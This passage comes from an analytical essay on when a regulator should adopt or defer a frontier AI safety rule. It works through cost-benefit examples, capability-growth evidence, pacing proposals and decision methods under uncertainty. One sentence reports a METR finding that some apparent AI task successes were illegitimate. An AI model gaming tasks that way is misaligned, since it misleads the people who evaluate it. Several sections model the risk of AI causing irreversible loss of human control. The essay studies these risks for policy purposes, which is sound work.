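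Even when only one step is irreversible, the theory is inconclusive if the agency can choose how strict a rule to adopt. Suppose it sets a rule now, knowing that it will learn more next year. If the news is bad, it will want a much stricter rule, and the safeguards that developers have already paid for will be useful. If the news is good, it will want no rule, and that spending will have been wasted. Whether the prospect of learning should make today's rule stricter or weaker depends on which effect is larger.

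In 1980, Larry Epstein worked out a condition for determining whether the prospect of learning favours a smaller or larger step today. It concerns how the value of a slightly larger step today changes with what the agency might believe tomorrow. If a graph of that relationship curves one way, a smaller step is favoured, and if it curves the other way, a larger one. In many models the graph doesn't curve consistently in either direction, so the theorem doesn't settle the question. Alistair and David Ulph showed in 1997 that a simple model of global warming does not meet the condition.

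*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from the research group Resources for the Future, reaches a more optimistic conclusion: the prospect of learning favours flexibility in more cases than economists had recognised, including whenever information is worth more to someone with more flexibility. The AI example meets this condition for compliance costs, because full information is worth nothing under a permanent rule, up to 9 under a repealable rule and 10.8 under deferral. This shows that learning favours waiting, but not that the effect is large enough to outweigh the harm during the delay.

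Charles Kolstad's 1996 work on greenhouse gases included both lasting pollution, which favors acting early, and sunk spending on pollution control, which favors waiting. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck 2001) also models a policy that has sunk costs and addresses irreversible damage. In such models, the best time to act depends on how large and how uncertain each irreversible loss is.

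Some of this literature seems to favour waiting, but it would be a mistake to apply that conclusion to AI. *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* notes that sunk costs and political inflexibility often have a larger effect than irreversible environmental damage. Greenhouse gases build up slowly, so a government that starts a year late can partly make up for it by cutting emissions faster afterwards, but no later rule can make up for an AI catastrophe. Such a catastrophe is more like crossing a tipping point, a threshold beyond which damage becomes irreversible, and the paper revisits the earlier result because a tipping point may change it.

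Golub (2012), in *Climate Policy and Uncertainty*, suggests a way to treat the two sides alike. He expects any initial climate policy to need changing later, so he would have regulators add one "correction cost" for damage that is worse than expected and another for emission cuts that cost more than expected. He calculates each as the price of an option. Treating both sides alike is useful, but an analyst who has already modelled the later decisions, as in the AI example, has counted at least part of these costs and should not count that part again.

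Small changes to the example show how each kind of irreversibility can alter the answer. Suppose only the sunk cost of the rule changes, rising from 2 to 5. With q and r at 100 percent, the repealable rule scores 18 and deferral scores 18.5, so waiting is better even though repeal is certain. Deferral becomes the better option once the sunk cost exceeds about 4.4.

The 10,000 in the example covers only the direct harm from a catastrophe. If a catastrophe also destroyed the government's ability to respond to other dangers, the country would lose the benefit of everything it might have learned and acted on later. Avoiding that loss has a quasi-option value too, but it favours acting now. If an analyst puts the loss at another 10,000 and the sunk cost is again 2, the net cost of waiting rises from 4 to 9. The quasi-option value of deferring the rule stays at 10.8, because it depends only on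 the compliance costs that waiting might save. Deferral then beats the permanent rule only if q is above 83 percent.

Both changes leave p at 10 percent and the hazard during the delay at 1 percent. People who disagree about AI would dispute the value of p, and faster capability growth could raise the hazard.

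## How fast capability growth changes the answer

So far, the example has assumed that the hazard stays constant throughout the delay and that the rule works as well in later years as on its first day. Neither assumption fits a technology that is improving quickly. If AI models become more dangerous while an agency studies them, assuming a constant hazard understates the expected harm from waiting. But requirements that suit today's models may not suit later ones, so growth also makes it riskier to fix a rule's terms now.

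### A hazard that rises during the delay

Deferral with full learning scores 18.8 whatever the hazard is during the delay, because no rule is in force to reduce it. The permanent rule does prevent some of that harm, and its score rises by 5 for each percentage point of hazard. With h as the hazard in percent:

permanent rule = 7 + 5h

Issuing the rule now scores 12 at the original hazard of 1 percent and beats deferral, which scores 18.8, once the hazard is above 2.36 percent. If the agency has only a 50 percent chance of learning the truth, deferral scores 13.4 and the threshold drops to 1.28 percent. The threshold is much lower for a repealable rule, at 0.56 percent if the agency is sure to learn the truth and to withdraw an unnecessary rule.

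Now suppose that the original delay lasts one year and the agency considers waiting for two. If models are dangerous, the hazard is 1 percent in the first year and 2 percent in the second. The rule costs another 1 to run in the second year, and the period after the delay stays as it was. The permanent rule then scores:

10% × (0.5% + 1% + 2%) × 10,000 − (2 + 1 + 1 + 10) = 35 − 14 = 21

The two-year deferral still scores at most 18.8, which is lower than the permanent rule's score, even if the research is certain to settle the question by the end of the second year. If the hazard had stayed at 1 percent in both years, the permanent rule would have scored 16 and waiting would have been better.

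A shorter deferral can still be worthwhile. If a one-year study were certain to settle the question, deferring for that year would score 28.7, above 21, because the agency could still act before the hazard doubled. A 34 percent chance of an answer within the first year is enough to justify waiting for it. But if the agency learns nothing that year, it needs an 83 percent chance of an answer in the second year to justify waiting again. An inconclusive study is therefore a poor reason to commission another while the hazard is rising.

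### A rule that ages

A rule can lose its effect if every new model passes the test it requires, or if attackers find a way around the safeguards it prescribes. A rule that covers only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power can also lose its effect when smaller models become just as dangerous.

Suppose a rule adopted today is only half as effective after the one-year delay, while a rule written at the end of the delay works fully. Today's rule then prevents 10 of the later harm instead of 20:

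5 + 10 − 13 = 2

Deferral scores 8 even if the agency learns nothing about whether models are dangerous, because the agency still learns what to require, a kind of learning that q does not measure. Today's rule would have to keep at least 80 percent of its later effect to match this deferral.

| Case | Permanent rule | Deferral, nothing learned about the danger | Deferral, full learning |
|---|---|---|---|
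| One-year delay, hazard of 1% | 12 | 8 | 18.8 |
| Two-year delay, hazard of 1% in both years | 16 | 8 | 18.8 |
| Two-year delay, hazard of 1% and then 2% | 21 | 8 | 18.8 |
| One-year delay, hazard of 1%, ageing rule | 2 | 8 | 18.8 |
| Two-year delay, hazard of 1% and then 2%, ageing rule | 11 | 8 | 18.8 |

In the last row, the two effects work in opposite directions. The permanent rule is better than deferral unless the agency has more than a 28 percent chance of learning the truth.

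Assuming that the later rule works fully favors deferral. At the average pace, a rule takes 37 months to protect anyone, so its substance would be about three years old when developers had to comply. If the later rule also lost half its effect, deferral would score 8.8 with full learning. With no learning, deferral would score zero, because the rule would no longer be worth adopting.

Being able to repeal a rule does little to offset its ageing. With full learning and certain repeal, a repealable rule that ages scores 11, compared with 18.8 for deferral. Repeal ends the costs an unnecessary rule imposes on developers, but it cannot make a necessary rule effective again. If the agency could also update the rule after the delay, at an extra upfront cost of 1 to developers, the score would rise to 20.9. An agency worried about ageing should therefore ask how quickly it could revise the rule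 before deciding to wait.

The agency should also ask which parts of a rule would become outdated. A duty to report serious incidents should work about as well for the models of 2030 as for those of 2027. A named test or a computing threshold probably would not, so the agency could leave those for later without delaying the rest.

### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measure of the pace of capability growth comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's time horizon is the time a human expert would need to complete tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. METR estimates it from more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A two-hour horizon refers to the expert's working time, and models usually finish such tasks several times faster.

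METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) reports that METR now estimates a doubling time of 129 days for the period since 2023, with a plausible range of 104 to 158. At 129 days, the horizon grows about sevenfold in a year. If the trend continued for the 37 months that an average rule takes to start protecting people, the horizon would grow about 400-fold. Nobody can be confident that the trend will continue, but METR has seen no evidence that growth is slowing.

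These figures overstate what the models can do in ordinary work. The tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, and METR finds that AI does worse on messier work. Metavert also cites a METR finding that at least 16 percent of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate.

METR's test has also become dated. METR introduced the measure in March 2025 and has since enlarged the set of tasks. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. As of October it had no estimates for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. If a rule had tied developers' duties to this measure, it would have needed a new set of tasks little more than a year after the measure appeared, which is less time than an agency usually takes to write a rule.

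The pace may also be increasing. In a study of research at Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as in the period up to October 2025. If AI speeds up the work that produces better AI, an agency that projects the last few years' growth rate forward will underestimate growth over the next few. Developers can miss this too. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had criticised the company's argument for overlooking the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially. It also considered Anthropic's survey of model use weak evidence about the overall risk, partly because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

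Revenue has been accelerating too. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first months of 2026. Growth sped up partly because Anthropic, the faster-growing company, made up more of the total.

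An agency should therefore include a case in which progress is faster than past trends suggest. But none of this evidence measures the hazard, which need not grow with revenue or test scores. The hazard could stay near zero for years and then jump when a model first becomes able to guide a novice through making a pathogen. It could also fall if safeguards improve faster than capabilities. If the agency knew that models would stay below the dangerous level throughout the delay, h would be zero and deferral would beat the permanent rule by 8 to 7, even if the agency learned nothing by waiting. Since the agency does not know when the jump will come, it should calculate the scores for several paths of the hazard, including a sudden rise during the delay.

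### Slowing the technology versus delaying the rule

Several economists have asked how quickly society should adopt a technology that may turn out to be dangerous. Most of this work is about slowing the technology. Delaying a rule usually does the opposite, because companies can develop and sell their products freely in the meantime. An agency therefore cannot cite a result that favours delaying the technology as a reason to defer its rule.

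In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) find that a technology that improves faster should sometimes be adopted more slowly. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, and some sectors using it will then be unable to switch back. Society learns about the danger only as time passes, and each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. The best policy is therefore to adopt the technology gradually at first and speed up later.

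The result that faster growth favours slower adoption assumes that a more capable technology does more damage after a disaster. Faster growth then raises the harm in every sector that cannot switch back to the old technology. It also pushes most of the benefits further into the future, so starting a few years late loses a smaller share of them. The result holds only if the harm is large, and only after a certain point, because early on faster growth can favour quicker adoption by making the old technology look worse.

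The working paper by Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) gives an example in which faster growth calls for slower adoption. The new technology has a 20 percent chance of ever causing a disaster. A disaster, if it happens, arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the technology then cannot switch away from it. If the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year, compared with 2 percent for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it grows at 3.8 percent, full adoption should take almost 60. After 40 years without a disaster, the estimated chance of one would still be about 3 percent.

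These times are far too long to guide an AI rule, and the inputs are only illustrative. The model also leaves out much that an agency would want to know. It assumes that society learns equally fast whether it uses the technology everywhere or nowhere, and that nobody can do research that makes the technology safer. Acemoglu and Lensman note that if regulation could prevent misuse, faster adoption of the technology might be better. Still, if a rule would slow the spread of dangerous models, their argument favours adopting it early.

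In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Joshua Gans (2024) changes the assumption about learning and often reaches the opposite conclusion. In his model, society discovers a harm only by using the technology, and wider use makes discovery more likely. He calls the alternative, learning without using the technology, "lab learning."

Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two equal periods, but also causes harm of 3 in each period if it is dangerous. With a 40 percent chance of danger, using it for one period loses 0.2 on average. But full use in the first period reveals whether AI is dangerous, and society can stop if it is. Society then has a 60 percent chance of gaining 1 in the second period, which adds 0.6 on average and makes the trial worth 0.4 overall. Society should therefore try the technology even though it expects a loss in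 the first period.

The case for rapid adoption is weaker if society cannot stop using the technology after the trial. At a 30 percent chance of danger, for example, full adoption is best if it is reversible, but only partial adoption if it is not. Gans considers the two extremes separately and says the recent push for regulation mostly concerns more familiar harms, such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. His argument has some force for those harms but much less for a catastrophe, because stopping afterwards would not undo the damage.

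Neither assumption about learning fits frontier AI well, because an agency can also learn from laboratory trials and developers' records. The agency should model the sources of evidence it actually has.

In a related paper, *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) finds that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting a technology in advance. This would support waiting to regulate many products. But he assumes that the harm from a technology is at most twice the value of a single step of improvement, which rules out disasters that would bankrupt the company responsible.

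### An adjustable speed limit

An agency might also worry that developers know more than it does and care less about harm to others. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) look for a policy that works well under those conditions. In their model, a firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back. The firm learns from scaling up and from waiting, and the regulator sees no more than the firm does. The firm gains more from success than the public does, or bears less of the harm.

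They find that the best policy is a cap on how far the firm can go in each period, with no penalty below the cap. The regulator adjusts the cap as it learns. This policy gives the public the highest worst-case payoff across every way the firm might learn and every preference of this kind it might have.

A cap works because the firm is keener to continue than the public is. Suppose this year's cap is level 3 and the firm stops at level 2 because its private tests look worrying. If even the firm prefers to stop, stopping benefits the public too. If the firm sees nothing worrying, it goes up to the cap, which the regulator would have chosen anyway on its own information. A tax that rises with each step does worse. The earlier paper *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) shows that under such a tax a firm might keep going for a long time on weak optimism, with potentially terrible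 results for the public. A fixed cap prevents this, and the paper recommends adjusting the cap if the regulator is also learning.

The 2026 paper also shows that if the technology can take only a finite number of levels, then among the policies with the best worst-case result, only the adjustable limit would never give a regulator reason to replace it later with a clearly better one. This matters to agencies because their leaders cannot bind their successors.

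This is a good argument for a particular form of rule, but it doesn't show when an agency should adopt one. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. They think the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight. The rule with the best worst-case result also may not have the highest expected net benefit, which an agency following Circular A-4 would still need to estimate. The theory also doesn't include a rival who ignores the limit.

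It does imply that deferral has a downside, however, because the firm can never scale back down. A regulator that sets its first limit late cannot set it below the level the firm has already reached. An adjustable limit also requires a regulator that can adjust it quickly. If each change took 29 months, the limit would be close to a fixed quota.

### Proposals to pace frontier development

In 2026 the idea of a speed limit moved from theory into policy proposals. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published about a week later, in August, sets out four ways the United States could start pacing development domestically. The group forecasts AI development and is mainly concerned with existential risk, meaning human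 extinction or permanent loss of control.

| Option | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pause on improving frontier models | Companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers | Companies could stockpile training data for later |
| Minimum shares of computing power | At least 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | Publishing may make companies do less useful safety research |
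| Limit on AI that does AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months earlier may help | Auditors have to decide what counts as AI research |
| Limit on risk | Each company may create less than a 1% existential risk per month | Estimates are subjective and open to pressure |

The group prefers the risk limit in principle, because companies would gain from making a model safer as well as from slowing down. But it would start with simpler measures, since nobody is yet ready to make the risk estimates. It acknowledges that 1 percent a month is an enormous risk compared with the Federal Aviation Administration's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for catastrophic failures.

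The members agree that aggressive pacing should begin by the time AI can fully automate software engineering, and their median estimates for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to start aggressive pacing now, but all support trying a moderate version immediately so that officials can learn how to run it. Such a pilot is a middle option between deferral and a full rule, and its main benefit might be to make a later rule faster and better.

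Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also called for pacing. According to the economist Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* argues that slowing down could allow a year or two for safety research and testing. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei likens slow political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He points out that AI could hardly program four years earlier and now does most of the coding at the leading developers. His company would bear some of the cost of pacing, but a slowdown could also protect its lead over smaller competitors, so an agency should check his claims against independent evidence.

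An agency could not simply adopt one of these options as an ordinary rule. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could require pacing today with little preparation, but it accepts that some of its proposals may need approval from Congress. The options would also cost far more than the testing and reporting duties in the example. If the agency had the legal power to impose them, it would need to compare them separately with deferral.

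### Keeping both a risk ceiling and a deadline

Supporters of pacing AI development want to keep the risk low without slowing the leading developers so much that a rival overtakes them. Gan asks whether a regulator can guarantee both. His answer depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured.

In his model, a developer divides its computing power among customers, capabilities research and safety research. More capable models are more dangerous, both while they are running and when the developer builds a stronger one. Safety research reduces both dangers, and what the developer learns from it continues to protect later models. The regulator sets a ceiling on the monthly hazard and a deadline, which limits how far any stage of development may fall behind its full-speed schedule.

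Gan takes his main inputs from the AI Futures Project's worked example. In that example, going at full speed from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost all mental work takes 18 months. The chance of an irreversible loss of human control during that time is 75 percent, or about 40 percent with limits based on risk assessments. The United States can delay for about 12 months before a rival catches up. Gan uses the fall from 75 to 40 percent to work out how productive safety research would have to be, and treats the result as his central estimate.

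The ceiling in his example is a hazard of about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies, or 4.9 percent in total. Without any safety research, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times this total, so the developer has to halve it almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if all computing power goes to safety, or 17.2 months for all of them. That is 57 percent of the 30 months the developer has, which include 18 at full speed and 12 of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the central estimate, no policy can both keep the hazard under the ceiling and limit the delay to 12 months.

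Gan then constructs a policy that works if productivity is at least 69 percent of the estimate. The developer puts all its computing power into safety for a year, then follows the original development path a year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research that would have needed half of it before needs only an eighth, and the rest still goes to safety. At 69 percent productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed benchmark. Customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years and get nothing for the first 30 months. If productivity is between 57 and 69 percent of the estimate, Gan cannot say whether any policy works.

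Better evidence about safety research would make the promises much cheaper. If the regulator could rule out anything below the central estimate, the cheapest policy of this type would cost customers only 4.1 percent of five-year value, again with an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. Such evidence might be more useful to an agency than another study of whether current models are dangerous.

The timing of a slowdown matters because the hazard rises steeply. At full speed, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. In Gan's main case, a one-year pause that moves research computing power into safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent if it begins at once, and no later start does better. If stronger AI makes safety research three times as productive and half the earlier knowledge stops applying to later models, the best time to start moves to the tenth month.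 The AI Futures Project, by contrast, thinks slowing down late is generally more valuable, because more capable AI can help with the safety work. The disagreement depends on how much of what researchers learn from today's models will still apply to later ones.

Slowing down can even increase the risk. If safety research achieves nothing, the minimum shares of computing power in Gan's example raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the developer spends longer running each dangerous model. A monthly ceiling also lets risk accumulate. Gan shows that a developer could meet the 4.9 percent total every month for 30 months and still have a 77 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, although the policies he simulates carry much less risk.

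All these figures depend on judgements that few people fully share. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median chances of 5 to 10 percent for very bad outcomes, far below 75 percent. Using a lower figure leaves the 57 and 69 percent thresholds unchanged only because he also lowers the ceiling. He also assumes that the developer obeys, that assessors can measure the hazard, and that computing power keeps growing whatever the rule says. The regulator in his model has a policy ready on the first day, but an agency that began work on an average federal rule that day would not finish within the 30 months.

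### Rivals that catch up

The main objection to pacing is that developers elsewhere, especially in China, would continue at full speed. The danger would still arrive, and the United States might have less influence over how it was handled. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind in capabilities but would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped. It expects catching up to take longer than the current gap because much of Chinese progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using methods discovered in the United States, so slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. If China came close to taking the lead, the United States could speed up again.

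That one-year figure is a judgement by people who favour pacing, and the result depends heavily on it. By Gan's formula, if the permitted delay were four months instead of 12, safety research would have to be at least 78 percent as productive as his central estimate, up from 57 percent. The option to speed up again is also uncertain, because officials would have to notice that a rival was catching up and reverse the policy within months. But the group expects that an international agreement could allow years and possibly decades of delay, and thinks experience with pacing at home would help set one up.

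The objection is weaker against the rule in the example, which requires testing, security and incident reports but does not limit how fast companies develop AI. Rivals could still reduce the rule's benefits. If half of the later hazard came from foreign models that the rule could not affect, the permanent rule would score 2, the same as if it had aged. Deferral would score 8.8 with full learning and 0 with no learning. An agency should therefore subtract foreign risks that its rule cannot reduce from the benefits of both acting now and acting later.

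Security requirements might even help the United States keep its lead. The AI Futures Project warns that American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so a rival might steal a breakthrough soon after it was made. A rule that made theft harder would slow that rival down, and deferring it would leave the models exposed for longer.

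## Comparing the options without agreed probabilities

The example uses a 10 percent chance that models are dangerous, but informed people disagree widely about that figure. An agency can still compare deferral with a rule by calculating the probability of danger at which the better option changes.

### What the Circular asks for

Under the 2003 Circular, agencies should do more analysis as the stakes rise. Every agency should disclose its main uncertainties and, where they matter, run sensitivity tests, changing the inputs to see whether the result changes. For a rule with effects of $1 billion or more a year, the agency should also present a formal probability analysis, giving a distribution of possible benefits and costs instead of a single estimate. The example rule would need this analysis because it costs developers $3 billion in its first year.

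An agency that lacks data can use expert judgement. The Circular mentions Delphi methods, in which experts give estimates anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their estimates. If scientists disagree too much for any probability distribution to be defensible, the agency can present scenarios without saying how likely each one is. For important effects it cannot quantify, it should use break-even analysis, which finds the value of an unknown at which two options are equally good. The Circular describes using this analysis to compare a rule with no rule, but it works just as well for comparing a rule with deferral.

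The Circular also tells agencies to generally assume that society is risk neutral, and to explain any other assumption. A risk-neutral analyst treats a 1 percent chance of losing $10 trillion the same as a certain loss of $100 billion. Many people would pay extra to avoid the gamble, as they do when they buy insurance. The default ignores that preference, so for frontier AI it probably favours waiting.

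### The break-even chance of danger

Let p, the chance that models are dangerous, take any value, and keep the example's other inputs, with full learning and certain repeal. In billions of dollars, the net benefits are:

permanent rule = 250p − 13

repealable rule = 250p − 13p − 3(1 − p) = 240p − 3

deferral = (200 − 12)p = 188p

The repealable rule costs 13 if models are dangerous and 3 if they are not. It beats deferral when:

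240p − 3 > 188p, so 52p > 3, so p > 5.8%

The permanent rule beats deferral when:

250p − 13 > 188p, so 62p > 13, so p > 21%

If p is between 5.8 and 21 percent, the agency should act now only if it can withdraw the rule later. The thresholds depend on the other inputs, some of which are as uncertain as p.

| Change to the example | Repealable rule beats deferral if p is above | Permanent rule beats deferral if p is above |
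|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 21% |
| 50% chance of learning the truth, 50% chance of repeal | 8.4% | 12.5% |
| Harm from a catastrophe counts double, to allow for risk aversion | 2.9% | 12% |
| Catastrophe costs $1 trillion instead of $10 trillion | 43% | 76% |
| Catastrophe costs $100 trillion | 0.6% | 2.5% |

The size of the catastrophe matters far more than the quality of the research, so an agency could calculate the break-even size instead. With p at 10 percent, the repealable rule beats deferral if a catastrophe would cost more than $5.6 trillion, equivalent to about 430,000 deaths.

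Break-even analysis settles the choice only if the agency can rule out some values of the unknown. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, gives the example of a rule that costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. The rule is worth adopting even if nobody can say which values in that range are more likely. Similarly, an agency confident that p is between 10 and 20 percent should choose the repealable rule. If it could say only that p is between 1 and 50 percent, it would know that the decision depends on p but still couldn't choose between the options. The legal scholar Daniel Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*, calls the case for regulatory break-even analysis "uneasy".

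### Expert estimates

In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

A Delphi study in late 2025 covered a shorter period and a wider range of harms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that 272 experts estimated, on average, a 21.5 percent chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by late 2030 if governments and companies add no new safeguards. With practical safeguards, the estimate stayed above 10 percent.

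These figures can't be compared directly with the thresholds, because p is the chance that models are dangerous, whereas the experts estimated the chance that a catastrophe happens. In the example, dangerous models have only about a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe over both periods, so the thresholds correspond to an overall chance of catastrophe of about 0.3 percent for the repealable rule and 1 percent for the permanent one. The survey median of 5 percent and the Delphi figure are both far higher.

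This doesn't prove that an agency should act now, because the experts were also considering different harms and periods. The 2023 question had no end date, so some of the risk may arise long after an agency could have studied it and written a rule. Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or caused more than $100 billion in financial losses. At $13 million a life, a million deaths equal $13 trillion, 130 times the financial threshold. If a catastrophe cost only $100 billion, the example rule would not be worth adopting even if models were certainly dangerous. The Delphi figures are also averages of experts' beliefs, and nobody can yet check them against outcomes.

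The estimates also depend heavily on who answers. Before a public event at Harvard, the audience's median answer to a similar question was about 50 percent, though people worried about AI were probably more likely to attend. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models the 2023 question. Their median answer was 10 percent, and nine in ten answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. This agreement is weak evidence, since the models probably learned from much of the same text.

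An agency would learn more by asking experts about the inputs it needs, such as the hazard during a one-year delay, the likely number of U.S. deaths, and how much of the hazard the proposed rule would remove. The answers would still be subjective, but the agency could use them in its calculation.

### Choosing by regret

Some methods don't use p. Decision theorists begin by discarding any option that is never better than another and is worse in at least one case. Dominitz and Manski (2025) explain in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that researchers broadly agree on this step but not on how to choose among the remaining options. In the example, the permanent rule drops out because the repealable rule does equally well if models are dangerous and costs 10 less if they are not. Having no rule also drops out if the agency ignores the $40 million cost of research,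 because deferral is then never worse. That leaves deferral and the repealable rule.

One way to choose is to compare each option's regret, which is how much worse it turns out than the best option in the same circumstances. The minimax regret method picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The figures in this table are in billions of dollars and are again based on the assumption of full learning and certain repeal.

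| Option | Net benefit if dangerous | Net benefit if not | Regret if dangerous | Regret if not | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repealable rule | 237 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Permanent rule | 237 | −13 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Deferral | 188 | 0 | 49 | 0 | 49 |
| No rule | 0 | 0 | 237 | 0 | 237 |

The repealable rule performs best in this comparison. Developers lose $3 billion if the rule proves unnecessary, while the public suffers $50 billion in expected harm that a rule would have prevented during the delay, less $1 billion saved in running costs, if deferral proves to be the mistake.

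Climate economists use the same method when they cannot agree on how likely each model is to be right. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) builds 100 model structures from published work and ranks policies by their largest regret. An older method, maximin, picks the option with the least bad worst case, and *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes it as often too conservative. The two methods agree only in special cases, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026). In the AI example, maximin ranks the permanent and repealable rules equally because they do equally well if AI models are dangerous.

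The regret table leaves out the probability of danger, p, even when the agency has some idea of it. If p were 1 percent, deferral would have an expected net benefit of $1.9 billion and the repealable rule an expected net loss of $0.6 billion, but the rule would still rank best in the table. The table also still depends on probabilities, because it uses the hazards of 1 and 4 percent, which people dispute just as much as p.

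The result can also depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose the agency adds a programme to speed up AI adoption, which would gain $60 billion if models were safe and nothing if they were dangerous. The programme's largest regret is $237 billion, so the method rejects it. But adding it raises every other option's regret in the safe case by $60 billion, which brings the largest regret to $63 billion for the repealable rule and $60 billion for deferral. Deferral becomes the best choice, although the payoffs of deferral and the rule have not changed.

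The method also covers only the cases the analyst lists. The table has no case in which a rule makes the danger worse, for example by moving development to less careful companies abroad. Adding one could greatly increase the regret from acting now.

### The dispute over deep uncertainty

Some scholars doubt that a figure like p means anything. They speak of "deep uncertainty", or Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight, when people can describe the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Sunstein thinks such uncertainty is real and may apply to AI. He quotes the Circular's advice on deferral and points out that an agency would, in principle, calculate the costs and benefits of delay, but the lack of information that makes delay attractive will probably make that calculation impossible.

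Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, argues that the concept of deep uncertainty is incoherent in practical policymaking. Someone may say that nobody can estimate the chance of a terrorist attack on the subway tomorrow, but if they still take the train, they are treating that chance as small. A regulator also has to choose, and even doing nothing assumes something about the odds. In the example, an agency that prefers deferral to a repealable rule is acting as though p were below 5.8 percent, even if it never states a figure.

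Phillips-Robins also argues that the main alternative, a precautionary rule such as maximin, leads to poor decisions. A regulator following such a rule would reject a drug likely to save thousands of lives because of a 0.001 percent chance that the trials had missed a serious long-term danger. The rule also doesn't help regulators choose when every option leaves some chance of the worst outcome, as every AI policy does.

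But Phillips-Robins wants agencies to supplement the numbers with detailed written reasons, because tiny probabilities of enormous losses can dominate a calculation. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion or more. With that figure in the example, the repealable rule would beat deferral whenever p was above 0.1 percent. The decision would then depend on whether p was, say, 0.05 or 0.2 percent, and no expert could tell which. The agency would need to explain in words how a catastrophe might happen and why the rule would help prevent it.

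Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, accepts that some probabilities cannot be quantified and wants agencies to use methods designed for that situation. He complains that the Circular recommends scenarios without explaining how to construct them or what to do with the results. He favours two methods, among others. The first, α-maxmin, scores each option by a weighted average of its worst and best cases, and the weight officials choose shows how pessimistic they are. In the second, robust decision making, analysts run a model under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, find where each policy fails and then redesign the policy. For frontier AI, this might show that deferral fails when the hazard rises early, and that a repealable rule fails when repeal is slow or later models make its tests obsolete.

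In the example, α-maxmin gives the same answer as ordinary probabilities. Danger is the worst case for every option, so the repealable rule beats deferral if officials give the worst case a weight above 5.8 percent, which is the same as the threshold for p. This supports Phillips-Robins' view that a decision implies a probability. Farber's method still has an advantage because it presents the weight as a judgement by accountable officials, not as a scientific finding. With many scenarios, the two approaches can give different answers because α-maxmin uses only the best and worst cases.

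The scholars disagree less about what an agency should publish. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* sets out Farber's proposed guidance. Under it, an agency would say that it cannot quantify a likelihood, explain why the outcome matters, summarise the credible evidence and give its own evaluation. An agency could follow this guidance and also publish a break-even figure. For a frontier AI rule above the $1 billion threshold, it would probably need to do both, because the Circular calls for formal probability analysis and the inputs would come largely from expert opinion.

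### Whether the costs of delay multiply

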